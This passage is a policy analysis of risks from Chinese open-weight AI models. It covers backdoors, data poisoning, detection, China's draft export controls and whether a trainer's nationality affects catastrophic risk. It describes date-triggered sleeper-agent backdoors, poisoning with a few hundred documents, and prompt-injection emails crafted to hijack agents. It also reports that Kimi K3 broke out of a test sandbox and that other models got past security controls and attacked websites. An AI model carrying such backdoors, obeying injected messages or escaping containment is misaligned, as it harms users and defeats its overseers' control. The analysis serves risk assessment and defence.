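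Training changes a model in response to the examples it sees. If none of them contains a backdoor's trigger, there is little to change what the model does when the trigger appears. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own customer records, which would lack the trigger, might weaken the backdoor by luck but couldn't count on it.

A backdoor can come from someone other than the trainer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that adding 250 doctored documents to the pre-training data of several models was enough to make each one produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The attack worked on a model with 600 million weights and on one with 13 billion, even though the larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

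Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and nobody has shown that so few documents would be enough to plant a subtle one, or to plant any behaviour in a model with a trillion weights. But anyone who can put text on the web could try to plant a behaviour in the models of any developer that trains on web pages, in China or the United States.

#### Finding one

Detection of simple backdoors has improved. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner for open-weight models that works because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then looks for fragments that cause unusual internal activity when they appear in a prompt. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights, less than a fiftieth of the size of GLM-5.3. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output.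 It would be much less able to catch a backdoor that made code slightly less secure in a different way each time.

#### Has anyone found one in a Chinese model?

Nobody had published solid evidence of a backdoor in a Chinese open-weight model when Semafor looked into the matter in July 2026. The House committees warned in November that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", but that is true of any model and is not a finding that a backdoor exists.

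Semafor reports that officials fear a backdoor that secretly sends out users' information. A file of weights can't do this on its own because it can't open a network connection. The danger arises when someone connects the model to email, a web browser or a company's files and lets it act without supervision. Some downloads also include code for loading the model, which could contain conventional malware, but a security team can read or replace that code.

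### What the weights let outsiders check

CAISI and CrowdStrike could study these models closely because the developers had published the weights. DeepSeek couldn't watch the tests or secretly change the model during them. With a hosted model, outsiders have to trust the host that every customer gets the same version and that it won't have changed by next week. Someone who downloads the weights can verify that they match the ones the testers examined, and can run them on a machine with no internet connection.

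Access to a model's internals also helps people find what its maker has hidden. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a secret aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. This only partly supports publishing weights, because people who download a Chinese model get the weights without the training data.

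No amount of testing can rule out a backdoor. If a model passed 30,250 tests without a failure, testers could be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about one in 10,000 prompts of the same kind, but that wouldn't cover a prompt containing a trigger they hadn't thought of. They can't try every trigger either, because a model with a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens has about 4 × 10²⁵ possible five-token phrases, which would take more than a trillion years to test at a million a second. Inspecting the weights may not help, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant backdoors in certain simple networks that no efficient inspection will find.

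For a company, running DeepSeek's weights is still safer than using DeepSeek's hosted service. Any backdoor in the weights could also be in the hosted model, and the service would receive the company's data as well. The remaining risk depends on what the model is allowed to do. A backdoor can do far less damage in a program that drafts summaries for a person to read than in an agent that controls a payment system.

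### When one flaw reaches thousands of derivatives

Suppose ten hospitals use ten unrelated models, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. The chance that all ten fail together is one in 10²⁰. If the hospitals use derivatives of the same model and a shared flaw causes every failure, the chance is one in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but in the second the hospitals can't help one another because their models all fail at once.

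A shared flaw could cause widespread failure if it survived in most derivatives and something set it off in many places at about the same time. The models would also have to be doing work that people couldn't quickly take over. R1's insecure code probably wouldn't cause failures in many places at once, because it would leave different weaknesses in different programs over months or years, and attackers would have to find them one by one.

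An attacker who wants to hijack agents built on a published model can download the original, perfect a malicious message in private, and then email it to thousands of companies whose agents might be derivatives of that model. The attacker wouldn't need to know which companies used one. The message might fail against derivatives whose owners had trained them differently, but sending it to the rest would take almost no extra effort.

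A backdoor triggered by a date would be the most dangerous kind, because many systems put the current date in the prompt. Copies around the world could then start misbehaving on the same day without anyone contacting them. This remains hypothetical for Chinese models, though *Sleeper Agents* used nearly the same trigger.

Hosted models can also fail together, perhaps more completely, since all of a model's customers may depend on a single version. Ordinary software has failed this way, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. Published weights don't update automatically, so a new flaw can't reach every copy overnight, and the thousands of derivatives differ at least somewhat from one another.

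Flaws are harder to fix in derivatives, because every owner has to hear about the flaw, recognise that it applies to them and replace the model themselves. That could take months even for a company like DoorDash, which knew which Chinese models it used. Firms that bought a product without knowing which model it was built on, as many of Cursor's customers did, might not realise that a warning about Kimi applied to them.

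## Will China's government let the strongest weights out?

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had been meeting AI developers to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai reportedly took part. Two of the agency's three anonymous sources said the limits under discussion would cover open models as well as closed ones, though perhaps only future ones. In his analysis of the report, *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Graham Webster pointed out that the government already had the power to limit open releases. It had not used that power, which suggested to him that officials were not very worried about open releases.

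In October, the ministry proposed requiring Chinese companies to get a licence before publishing their strongest models. It says it would grant these licences automatically. If it does, the proposal would hardly change how many actors hold these models, but it would give Beijing a convenient way to stop a release.

### What is in force and what is a draft

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The official text is MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), or Announcement No. 48.

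One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect the same day. Until the ministries finish revising the catalogue, a company must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and must also register any exports already under way. The requirement applies if the company sells the technology to a foreign owner, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign party take control of it, and the ministry can add other cases. The company reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price.

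Registering an export is different from asking permission for it. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), describes registration as a way for the ministry to learn about exports and guard against risks. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for such a system in earlier revisions of the catalogue and suggests that the ministry is collecting data to help it decide what to license.

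The announcement doesn't explicitly say that publishing weights counts as an export. But an open licence allows foreigners to use the technology, and the registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases.

The additions to the catalogue were only a draft, open for public comment until 15 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), which the Korean law firm posted on 1 December, says the final scope is still to be determined. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, also treats the additions as a proposal. The previous revision took from January to July 2025, so the wait doesn't mean that the ministries are having second thoughts.

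### Which models would need a licence

A model would fall under the restrictions if it met any one of three tests.

| Test | Threshold | Chinese models over it in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10²⁶ operations | None; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Size | 2 trillion weights | Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 |
| Rank at the time of export | World's top ten on any of several measures | Depends on whose ranking the ministry uses |

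The licence requirement would apply to the weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture, and methods for speeding up training or inference. The examples in the table come from ChinaTalk, which relied on Epoch AI's estimates.

The computation threshold matches one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and for now it is too high to matter. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so by the usual rule of thumb Moonshot would have had to train it on 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. That is about five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4.

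The size test would soon apply to more companies. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no model above two trillion weights, but ChinaTalk expects their next releases to pass that mark. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). However, a developer could choose to keep its model just under the limit.

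The rank test is the vaguest. It refers to leading Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industry platforms, without naming any. The possible measures include overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, training efficiency and safety, so a model might need a licence for ranking in the top ten on safety.

The draft would also require companies to get a licence to export a model trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. This would apply even if the data itself stayed in China. There are exceptions, including one for data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The draft would ban the export of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category.

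### Where the bans begin

Six of the 23 AI entries are outright bans. The most important for catastrophic risk covers AI technology that generates malicious code, changes it to avoid detection and adapts to a target's defences. It applies only if the technology exceeds certain performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, the military or core government systems. Alex Colville, who studies Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, adds in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the abilities covered include escaping from a sandbox and self-replication. The other bans cover high-performance agents for similarly sensitive settings and some systems for detecting deepfakes.

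The ban would cover AI that generates malicious code, while AI that helps find vulnerabilities would need only a licence. This distinction is hard to apply to a model like GLM-5.3, which finds flaws and also builds working exploits for them. If officials decided that building exploits counted as generating malicious code, Z.ai could not lawfully publish a successor with the same skill. Automatic licences would not help, because they cover only restricted technologies. If officials applied the ban only to purpose-built attack tools, Z.ai might be able to publish a much more dangerous model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think a system's intended use may affect how officials classify it. For cyber risk, this decision matters more than the two-trillion-weight limit, since GLM-5.3 is far below that limit at 753 billion weights.

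### The same model by different routes

ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces a Q&A in which the ministry explained its proposed exemptions. The treatment of a restricted model would depend on how the company delivers it to foreigners.

| Route | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| App, website or programming interface | No export licence |
| Lightweight version running on the user's device | No export licence |
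| Weights already public | No export licence |
| First publication of the weights | Automatic licence |
| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Weights supplied privately to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

The ministry's general principle is that a company exports a technology when the technology itself moves from China to another country, which doesn't happen when someone uses a model through a website.

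Oddly, however, Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to give the weights of a new restricted model to one foreign bank under a strict contract, but only an automatic licence to release them to everyone. A company that found ordinary licences slow might publish a model it would otherwise have supplied privately, and more people would then have the weights.

The effect of an automatic licence would depend on how it worked in practice. The ministry says that companies would basically be able to export as soon as they had reported. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology. China has had automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, and those usually take ten working days. A similar wait for weights would be about as long as the eleven days that Moonshot and Z.ai each took between announcing a model and publishing it, so the companies could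 apply on the day of the announcement and lose very little time.

### Kimi K3 and a smaller model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so the size test covers it. If Moonshot were publishing the model for the first time under the proposed rules, it would have to get an automatic licence beforehand. But Moonshot published the weights in July, so they should be exempt as public technology. The exemption would not cover anything Moonshot has kept private, such as unpublished training code.

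The exemption probably covers the published weights, but this isn't certain. It applies to technology that has become public through open source, academic papers or similar means, and the ministry's answers don't define open source. K3's custom licence would not meet the usual definition, but Chinese officials tend to use the term loosely.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a much smaller model, but the rank test could cover it. Colville reports that it was the most used model on OpenRouter in October, and points out that state media treat OpenRouter's rankings as a measure of Chinese models' popularity abroad. Its weights are also already public, but if the next version ranked in the top ten when DeepSeek wanted to publish it, DeepSeek would need an automatic licence, just as Moonshot would for a model ten times the size.

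A new model has no usage record, though, so a developer that published the weights on the first day could argue that the model had no usage rank. If the developer first offered hosted access while it tested for dangerous abilities, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, the model might reach the top ten and need a licence before the weights came out. Unless the final rules deal with this, they could slightly discourage the more careful way of releasing a model.

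The draft could also affect software other than models. On 20 October DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that helps models run more efficiently. Colville argues that DeepInfer might count as inference technology for a top-ten model and so need its own licence.

### What the companies did next

On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account belonging to the state broadcaster, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had used the registration system and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. Both companies finished within six days of the announcement. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) reports the post, which did not say what they had registered. DeepInfer would fit the dates.

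The account had an obvious interest in reassuring people, and investors seem to have believed it. MiniMax's shares rose almost 17 per cent the next day and Z.ai's more than 8 per cent, according to World Journal's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權*. Still, a quick registration while the rules are a draft is weak evidence of how the ministry would treat a licence application for a model it disliked.

Other companies changed the models themselves. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson reported on 17 November that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both models were weaker at attack and better at defence. Alibaba released its latest Qwen flagship without the weights.

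Ding and Anderson present these changes as following the proposed ban on attack tools. That is plausible, since a company that wants to keep publishing has good reason to avoid anything a ban with unclear limits might cover. But the companies also had other reasons. CrowdStrike had just described attacks on 14 countries by hackers using a DeepSeek model, and no developer would want its own model named in a similar report. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm".

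In July Webster named two signs that Beijing was limiting open models. Developers that used to publish their best models would start to keep them closed, or published models would come with limits the government had required. By November something resembling each sign had appeared, but neither was clear. Alibaba had kept flagships closed before, apparently for business reasons, and nobody has shown that officials told Tencent or Moonshot to weaken anything. GLM-5.3, the open model with the strongest known exploit-building ability, could still be downloaded. The reductions could therefore affect only what later models add beyond GLM-5.3, and retraining might undo them.

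### What Beijing may want

The ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who agree. The procedure is familiar, but this revision is much larger than the one in July 2025, which consisted of one addition, three removals and one change, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). This one proposes 40 additions and came with an unprecedented registration requirement. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, called it "more than routine maintenance".

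*陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, from Taiwan's UDN, describes the draft as retaliation for American controls on AI chips. The controls may well be part of the background, but Yuyuan Tantian says officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026, so it was probably not a hurried response to any one American measure. That timeline also means work started before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, though the drafters kept adjusting the AI entries as the technology changed.

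#### Preventing misuse

The ministry says it wants to keep attack tools away from "non-state actors or malicious entities". The ban on malicious-code technology fits that aim, as does the same announcement's ban on methods of making dangerous microbes more harmful. The exemption for hosted services also fits, because the host can watch what its customers do.

Worry about misuse is a much weaker explanation for the rules for large models, which make it easier to give a model to the whole world than to one known customer. Export controls also do nothing about criminals inside China, where the suspect in the South Korean bank attacks was reportedly based, so domestic rules would have to deal with them. Ding and Anderson report that China's economic planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

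#### Guarding a valuable asset

ChinaTalk argues that several of the controls, including those on large models and chip design, are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. It connects the registration rule on foreign control to Manus, an AI startup founded in China that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. Under the new rules, they could treat such a sale as a technology export. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times that the catalogue helps stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies.

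The rank test supports this explanation. A model leaves the top ten when ten others overtake it, which makes it less valuable but no safer. The ministry has also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That policy is better suited to protecting a commercial lead than to keeping dangerous tools out of the wrong hands. But publishing a model's weights gives most of the asset away, so the promise of automatic licences is as hard to explain under this theory as under the last one. The most likely reason for the promise is that Beijing also wants the influence that open models bring and has publicly committed to supporting them.

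#### Leverage over foreign users

In April 2025 China required export licences for rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and issued them slowly, which severely disrupted supplies abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules*, a second article on the October measures, suggests that regulators have been looking for other exports to restrict in the same way, including tunnel-boring machines and solar equipment. Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off access to its models, but is not doing so.

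Withholding weights would give Beijing less leverage than withholding rare earths, because factories need a steady supply of magnets, while a downloaded model keeps working. If Beijing stopped new releases, foreign users would fall behind gradually and have months to find another supplier. A publishing ban also can't target one country, because anyone can download public weights. Beijing could put pressure on a particular country through private licences and overseas servers, or by cutting off hosted services, but the draft does not restrict hosted services.

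Any licensing system creates some leverage, so the draft's existence is weak evidence that leverage was the aim. The bans seem meant to prevent misuse, while the size and rank tests seem meant more to protect an industry. Officials in different parts of the government may have wanted different things from the draft.

#### What would settle it

It will be easier to tell which aim came first if the final text drops automatic licences for open releases, or keeps them only for models without strong attack skills. After that, the most useful evidence will be which applications the ministry delays or refuses. Blocking a small model that was good at writing malware while approving a larger, harmless one would suggest a concern with misuse. If the ministry held back the best models whether or not they had strong attack skills, then allowed their release once competitors had caught up, it would seem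 to be guarding an asset. Delays in private licences for one country during a trade dispute would suggest that it was using them as leverage. A year of approvals within days would support the ministry's claim that little has changed.

Government refusals may be hard to detect, however. An official could advise a company not to publish its weights, and the company could call this a business decision. Alibaba's latest flagship may or may not be such a case. It would be a clearer signal if DeepSeek withheld the weights of a new flagship, because it has published so consistently. Government pressure would then be one of the first explanations to consider.

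## Does it matter less, or more, who trained the model?

Beijing's draft rules would bind Moonshot and Z.ai because they are Chinese companies. But once either publishes a model, a hospital in Kenya or a criminal in Brazil can download it, and the file would work the same way if a California company had made it. So it is unclear whether, or how much, the trainer's identity affects catastrophic risk.

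A trainer's identity can mean its nationality, its intentions or its release policy. Nationality determines which government can give the trainer orders. Intentions are what the trainer wants from the model and how much it minds harm to other people. Release policy is its decision on who gets the model, in what form and when. Nationality doesn't determine release policy, though people often say "Chinese models" when they mean "downloadable models". Alibaba has published some flagship models and kept others closed, and OpenAI published gpt-oss while keeping its stronger models closed.

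A formula from Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, helps to separate them. A private laboratory picks the release policy r that gives the largest value of

U = π − χJ,

where π is its profit under that policy, J is the total harm that follows, and χ is the share of the harm that it counts as its own cost. Suppose that publishing a model would earn the trainer 10 and cause harm of 20, while hosting it would earn 6 and cause harm of 5. The trainer will publish if χ is below about 0.27.

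The trainer's intentions affect χ, which is how much of the harm it counts. Nationality can affect χ too, since a company that victims can sue has reason to count more of the harm. It can also affect π, the gain from publishing, since a company that is short of chips may gain more. But J, the harm itself, depends only on the policy, so if two trainers publish the same model, the formula gives the same harm for both, whatever their motives or nationality.

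### The argument that it matters less

The full argument has four steps:

1. After publication, users decide what the model does.
2. The trainer can no longer favour one user or stop another.
3. If this trainer had held back, another would soon have published something similar.
4. So the risk depends on the capability being public, and hardly at all on who made it public.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that it would be irresponsible for anyone to publish a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. Others could fine-tune it on virology papers, for example, and nobody could monitor what they did with it. Their argument doesn't depend on which country trained the model. An article from Tech Policy Press also treats foreign and domestic models alike. It opposes banning open models but argues that all developers should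 have a duty to reduce foreseeable risks.

Neither position depends on the claim that another trainer would soon publish. Both are in tension with it, because a trainer's restraint would achieve little if a competitor were always about to release the same thing.

#### What users and trainers can still do

The trainer's defaults still matter because many users never change a published model's weights, although users mostly decide what the model does. Commey gives an example with invented numbers, in which removable safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's benefit to legitimate defenders by 13 per cent. The example is useful because it separates opportunistic misuse from other kinds. Default refusals may stop a bored teenager but not a group with an engineer, which is the more likely source of catastrophic misuse.

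The claim that a trainer can't favour anyone is also mostly true. The exceptions arise before publication, when the trainer can give partners early access (as Z.ai did), plant a backdoor, or keep a better model for itself.

#### How many months one trainer's restraint buys

The claim that somebody else would soon have published is the easiest to test, because open releases have dates. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard, gives a timeline of the main ones. To estimate what would have happened if a trainer had withheld a model, the table below shows when another trainer published one that was roughly as good.

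The last column applies a formula that Commey uses for a different purpose, to work out whether early access gives defenders a useful head start. Defenders finish deploying their protection at rate μ, adversaries obtain the capability some other way at rate λ, and the weights become public after a time τ. The chance that a defender finishes first is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In Commey's example, a defender takes about five months on average and an adversary just over a year.

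| Model withheld | Next comparable open model from another trainer | Delay gained | Chance that a defender with early access finishes in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 | 99 days | 44% |
| Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 | 17 days | 11% |
| GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | 41 days | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | 29 days | 17% |
| GLM-5.3, for building exploits | None known by the end of October 2026 | Over 60 days | Over 30% |

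One trainer's restraint would have delayed the spread of general ability by between two and a half weeks and a little over three months, which supports the argument that it matters less who publishes. The exception is building exploits, where Z.ai could have delayed the spread by at least two months. In Commey's example, the eleven days Z.ai waited give a defender a 7 per cent chance.

The comparisons are rough, since no two models match on everything. They may also understate the delay, because the second trainer often learned from the first one's release. If DeepSeek had withheld R1 and its methods, Qwen3 might have come later. GPT-2 is an older example. OpenAI withheld the full model in February 2019 and released it in November, but two graduate students had already released their own copy in August, using OpenAI's published description.

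Predictions of how soon a competitor will arrive have been poor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with Kimi K3, which was released ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. K3 was weak evidence against Amodei's estimate, since it couldn't build complete browser exploits. GLM-5.3 was better evidence, because it seems to have lagged by under five months on that skill.

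The gaps may now be growing. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Reuters, in The Business Times) says that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot reportedly expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to twelve or more if it loses access to chips abroad. If a competitor's release falls at a random point in Moonshot's cycle, the average wait for Moonshot's next model would rise from three months to six. The report relies on anonymous sources, and Z.ai did release a smaller update, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. Still, the report shows that the length of the gaps depends on conditions that governments and other companies can change.

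A month of delay can also matter more than it used to. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was probably six months behind the closed frontier, a smaller gap than for earlier open models, but added that "the months are denser now". When models improve quickly, each month gives defenders better tools, provided they get access first.

#### Whom the delay holds back

Restraint doesn't delay everybody equally. An intelligence agency might steal a closed model's weights or distil it, while a volunteer who maintains open-source software can do neither. Commey shows that publication adds an expected capability of

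q × e^(−λt)

to each group by time t, where q is how useful the model is to that group and λ is how quickly it finds a substitute. With Commey's example rates and equal usefulness, publication adds about 0.39 to a sophisticated adversary after one year and 0.50 to a defender. It adds nearly 1 to an opportunistic criminal with no other way of getting the capability.

This weakens the case for restraint as a defense against states and strengthens it as a defense against amateurs. The case also depends on where the substitute comes from. Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes independently. That fits theft and distillation, but a competitor's open release reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day. If the expected substitute is another published model, restraint delays both sides about equally.

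Commey then compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access is best in 25 per cent of the cases where sophisticated adversaries find substitutes slowly, and in 13 per cent where they find them fast. The amount of opportunistic misuse makes a much bigger difference. Controlled access is best in under 3 per cent of cases where it is low and 38 per cent where it is high. These percentages are shares of the chosen combinations, not probabilities. Still, they suggest that people who say "someone else would publish anyway" are often focusing on the less important factor, how quickly adversaries find substitutes.

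Whether a capability is public matters a great deal, but one trainer can hasten or delay its becoming public by weeks or months. The position in *Superintelligence Strategy* is easier to defend than the claim that restraint is useless, at least for capabilities that few trainers have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, so nobody can say how much harm a delay of weeks or months would prevent.

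### The argument that it matters more

The first trainer to publish its model's weights decides what everyone else gets, and when. If it was careless, nobody else can later take the precautions it skipped, and any flaws in the model spread with the weights. Its government decides which rules the trainer has to follow.

#### Care before release

Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, make the best practical case for why the trainer matters. They argue that the developer of an open model should judge it by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from it. They also think the threshold for dangerous ability should be lower for an open model than for a closed one, because the open model's developer can't rely on monitoring. A trainer that tests only the finished model, with its refusals intact, could misjudge the danger of releasing it.

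Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards widens as models grow. So with the largest models, what the trainer taught them matters more relative to whether they refuse harmful requests.

Chinese open-weight developers have made quite different choices about cyber skills. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, while Tencent and Moonshot weakened these skills in Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The difference comes from what each company chose to teach its model, perhaps with Beijing's draft in mind. Nationality and openness don't explain it, since all three companies are Chinese and have published weights.

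How carefully a developer guards against misuse matters most when its model would be the first to have a dangerous skill. Otherwise, an attacker who can't get the help they want from K3.1 Pro can download GLM-5.3 instead.

#### Flaws and unwanted behaviour

Users of a published model also inherit its trainer's mistakes. The computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they can't fully examine, because "we might not know what's in there". The trainer's intentions matter because it might hide something on purpose, but its competence matters too, because a serious flaw can reach just as many users if it was accidental.

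The same is true if the danger is that people lose control of the model itself. Whoever trains the model shapes how it behaves without instructions, and publishing it spreads that behaviour to every copy. Tse and colleagues leave this danger out of their list of risks, saying there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That may be right today, but if a badly behaved model did appear, its trainer could not shut down downloaded copies as it could a hosted one.

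There is little sign that a developer's nationality determines whether its models stay contained. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had got past security controls in the summer of 2026 and attacked outside websites. These cases are too few and too different to rank the two countries, but they give no reason to think that a model trained by an American company will stay contained during testing.

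#### Which government makes the rules

A developer's nationality matters most because it affects which laws apply. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the US government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, responded by calling for "permissionless innovation". Axios interprets this as an argument that America would be building approval gates that Beijing would never use. Sacks had a point, since Washington can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, but three months later Beijing proposed its own approval gate.

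In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concludes that the Chinese government wants both AI development and security but has not yet decided how to balance them. Webster points out that Xi Jinping's July speech praised open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. A Chinese regulation also commits the state to giving development and security equal emphasis.

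Nationality therefore matters in a way that the argument from substitutes leaves out. The gaps in the table above apply only if one trainer holds back while the others carry on. But Beijing could stop nearly all the leading open-weight developers at once. The next comparable release would then have to come from a trainer outside China that is further behind, and the gap would probably be longer than any in the table.

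A trainer's release policy also affects which rules apply to it, and a trainer that keeps its weights private can face stricter rules than one that publishes them. US export controls cover the weights of advanced closed models under entry 4E091, though the Commerce Department does not currently enforce it. Another Tech Policy Press article notes that the entry has so far not been applied to open-weight models, because nobody can control the spread of a published file. But the US government did restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's hosted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose weights had never left the company's servers.

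### The same policy in another country

Comparing Chinese open-weight models with American and European ones shows most clearly what the developer's nationality changes, because the release policy is the same. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss, Nvidia those of the Nemotron family, and the French company Mistral those of Mistral Large 4. Meta published Muse Glimmer in August 2026.

OpenAI's biology tests allow a fairly direct comparison of American and Chinese open models. One test covered the practical knowledge that laboratory workers pick up by experience and how to fix failed experiments. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model at the time. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's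 estimate for human experts. On this test, at least, it made little difference whether an American or a Chinese company had trained the open model.

More people could run the American model gpt-oss-120b than the Chinese model Kimi K2, though critics of Chinese models might expect the reverse. gpt-oss-120b fits on one chip, while Kimi K2 needs a large server. If the two give a dangerous user similar help, a larger number of dangerous users could get that help from the American model.

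The misuse tests OpenAI runs before release don't depend on its nationality either, since a Chinese developer could run them too. Tse and colleagues recommend this sort of testing, and Z.ai helped write the recommendation.

The developer's nationality makes almost no difference to the risk of misuse. If an American company had published a model identical to GLM-5.3 on the same day, the model would require the same hardware and produce the same exploits. Some banks and government agencies that avoid Chinese software would adopt it, but few of them are likely to misuse it.

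If an American company had trained the model instead of a Chinese one, an American ministry would have less reason to fear a backdoor planted for Beijing, and a Chinese ministry would have more reason to fear one planted for Washington. Nvidia reduces this problem somewhat by publishing much of Nemotron's training data, as Lambert notes, though not all of it. A company in any country could adopt the same release policy.

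A model's national label can also obscure where its training data came from. According to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, the American startup Thinking Machines pre-trained its open model Inkling itself but started the post-training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Inkling is legally an American model, but it learned partly from a Chinese one, which may itself have learned from American models.

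Who trained the model matters mainly because Chinese companies currently publish the strongest open models. In 2026, a decision by Z.ai or Moonshot therefore affects what people who hold open weights can do more than a decision by Nvidia or Mistral does. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the world towards Chinese models. That is probably right while American open models are behind, but it would stop being right if an American company were about to publish a model with a dangerous skill that no Chinese model had.

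### The same country with another policy

Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, which allows the opposite comparison, because only the release policy has changed. The company is still Chinese, is subject to the same laws, has the same shareholders, and probably has much the same aims.

When Alibaba keeps a model's weights closed, only Alibaba and any partner or agency it gives them to can hold a copy, rather than anyone with the hardware. Alibaba also keeps the usual powers of a host, including cutting users off, and outside researchers can't examine the weights.

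Alibaba's decision alone may do little about misuse, since attackers can still use models published by other companies. The table shows the effect of the policy alone for a model with GLM-5.3's abilities, assuming that no comparable model is public.

| Trainer and policy | Possible holders | Who can stop a user | Whose orders control access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, published weights | Anyone with the hardware | Only a host, for its own customers | Nobody's |
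| American, published weights | Anyone with the hardware | Only a host, for its own customers | Nobody's |
| Chinese, closed | The trainer and those it gives the file to | The trainer | The trainer's and Beijing's |
| American, closed | The trainer and those it gives the file to | The trainer | The trainer's and Washington's |

Changing the trainer's country would change nothing in the table if the weights are published, but it would change who controls access if they are closed. Publication therefore makes the trainer's nationality and later intentions matter less for misuse, because the trainer can no longer control access to the model. It also makes the trainer's choices before publication matter more, because they reach everyone and nobody can reverse them.

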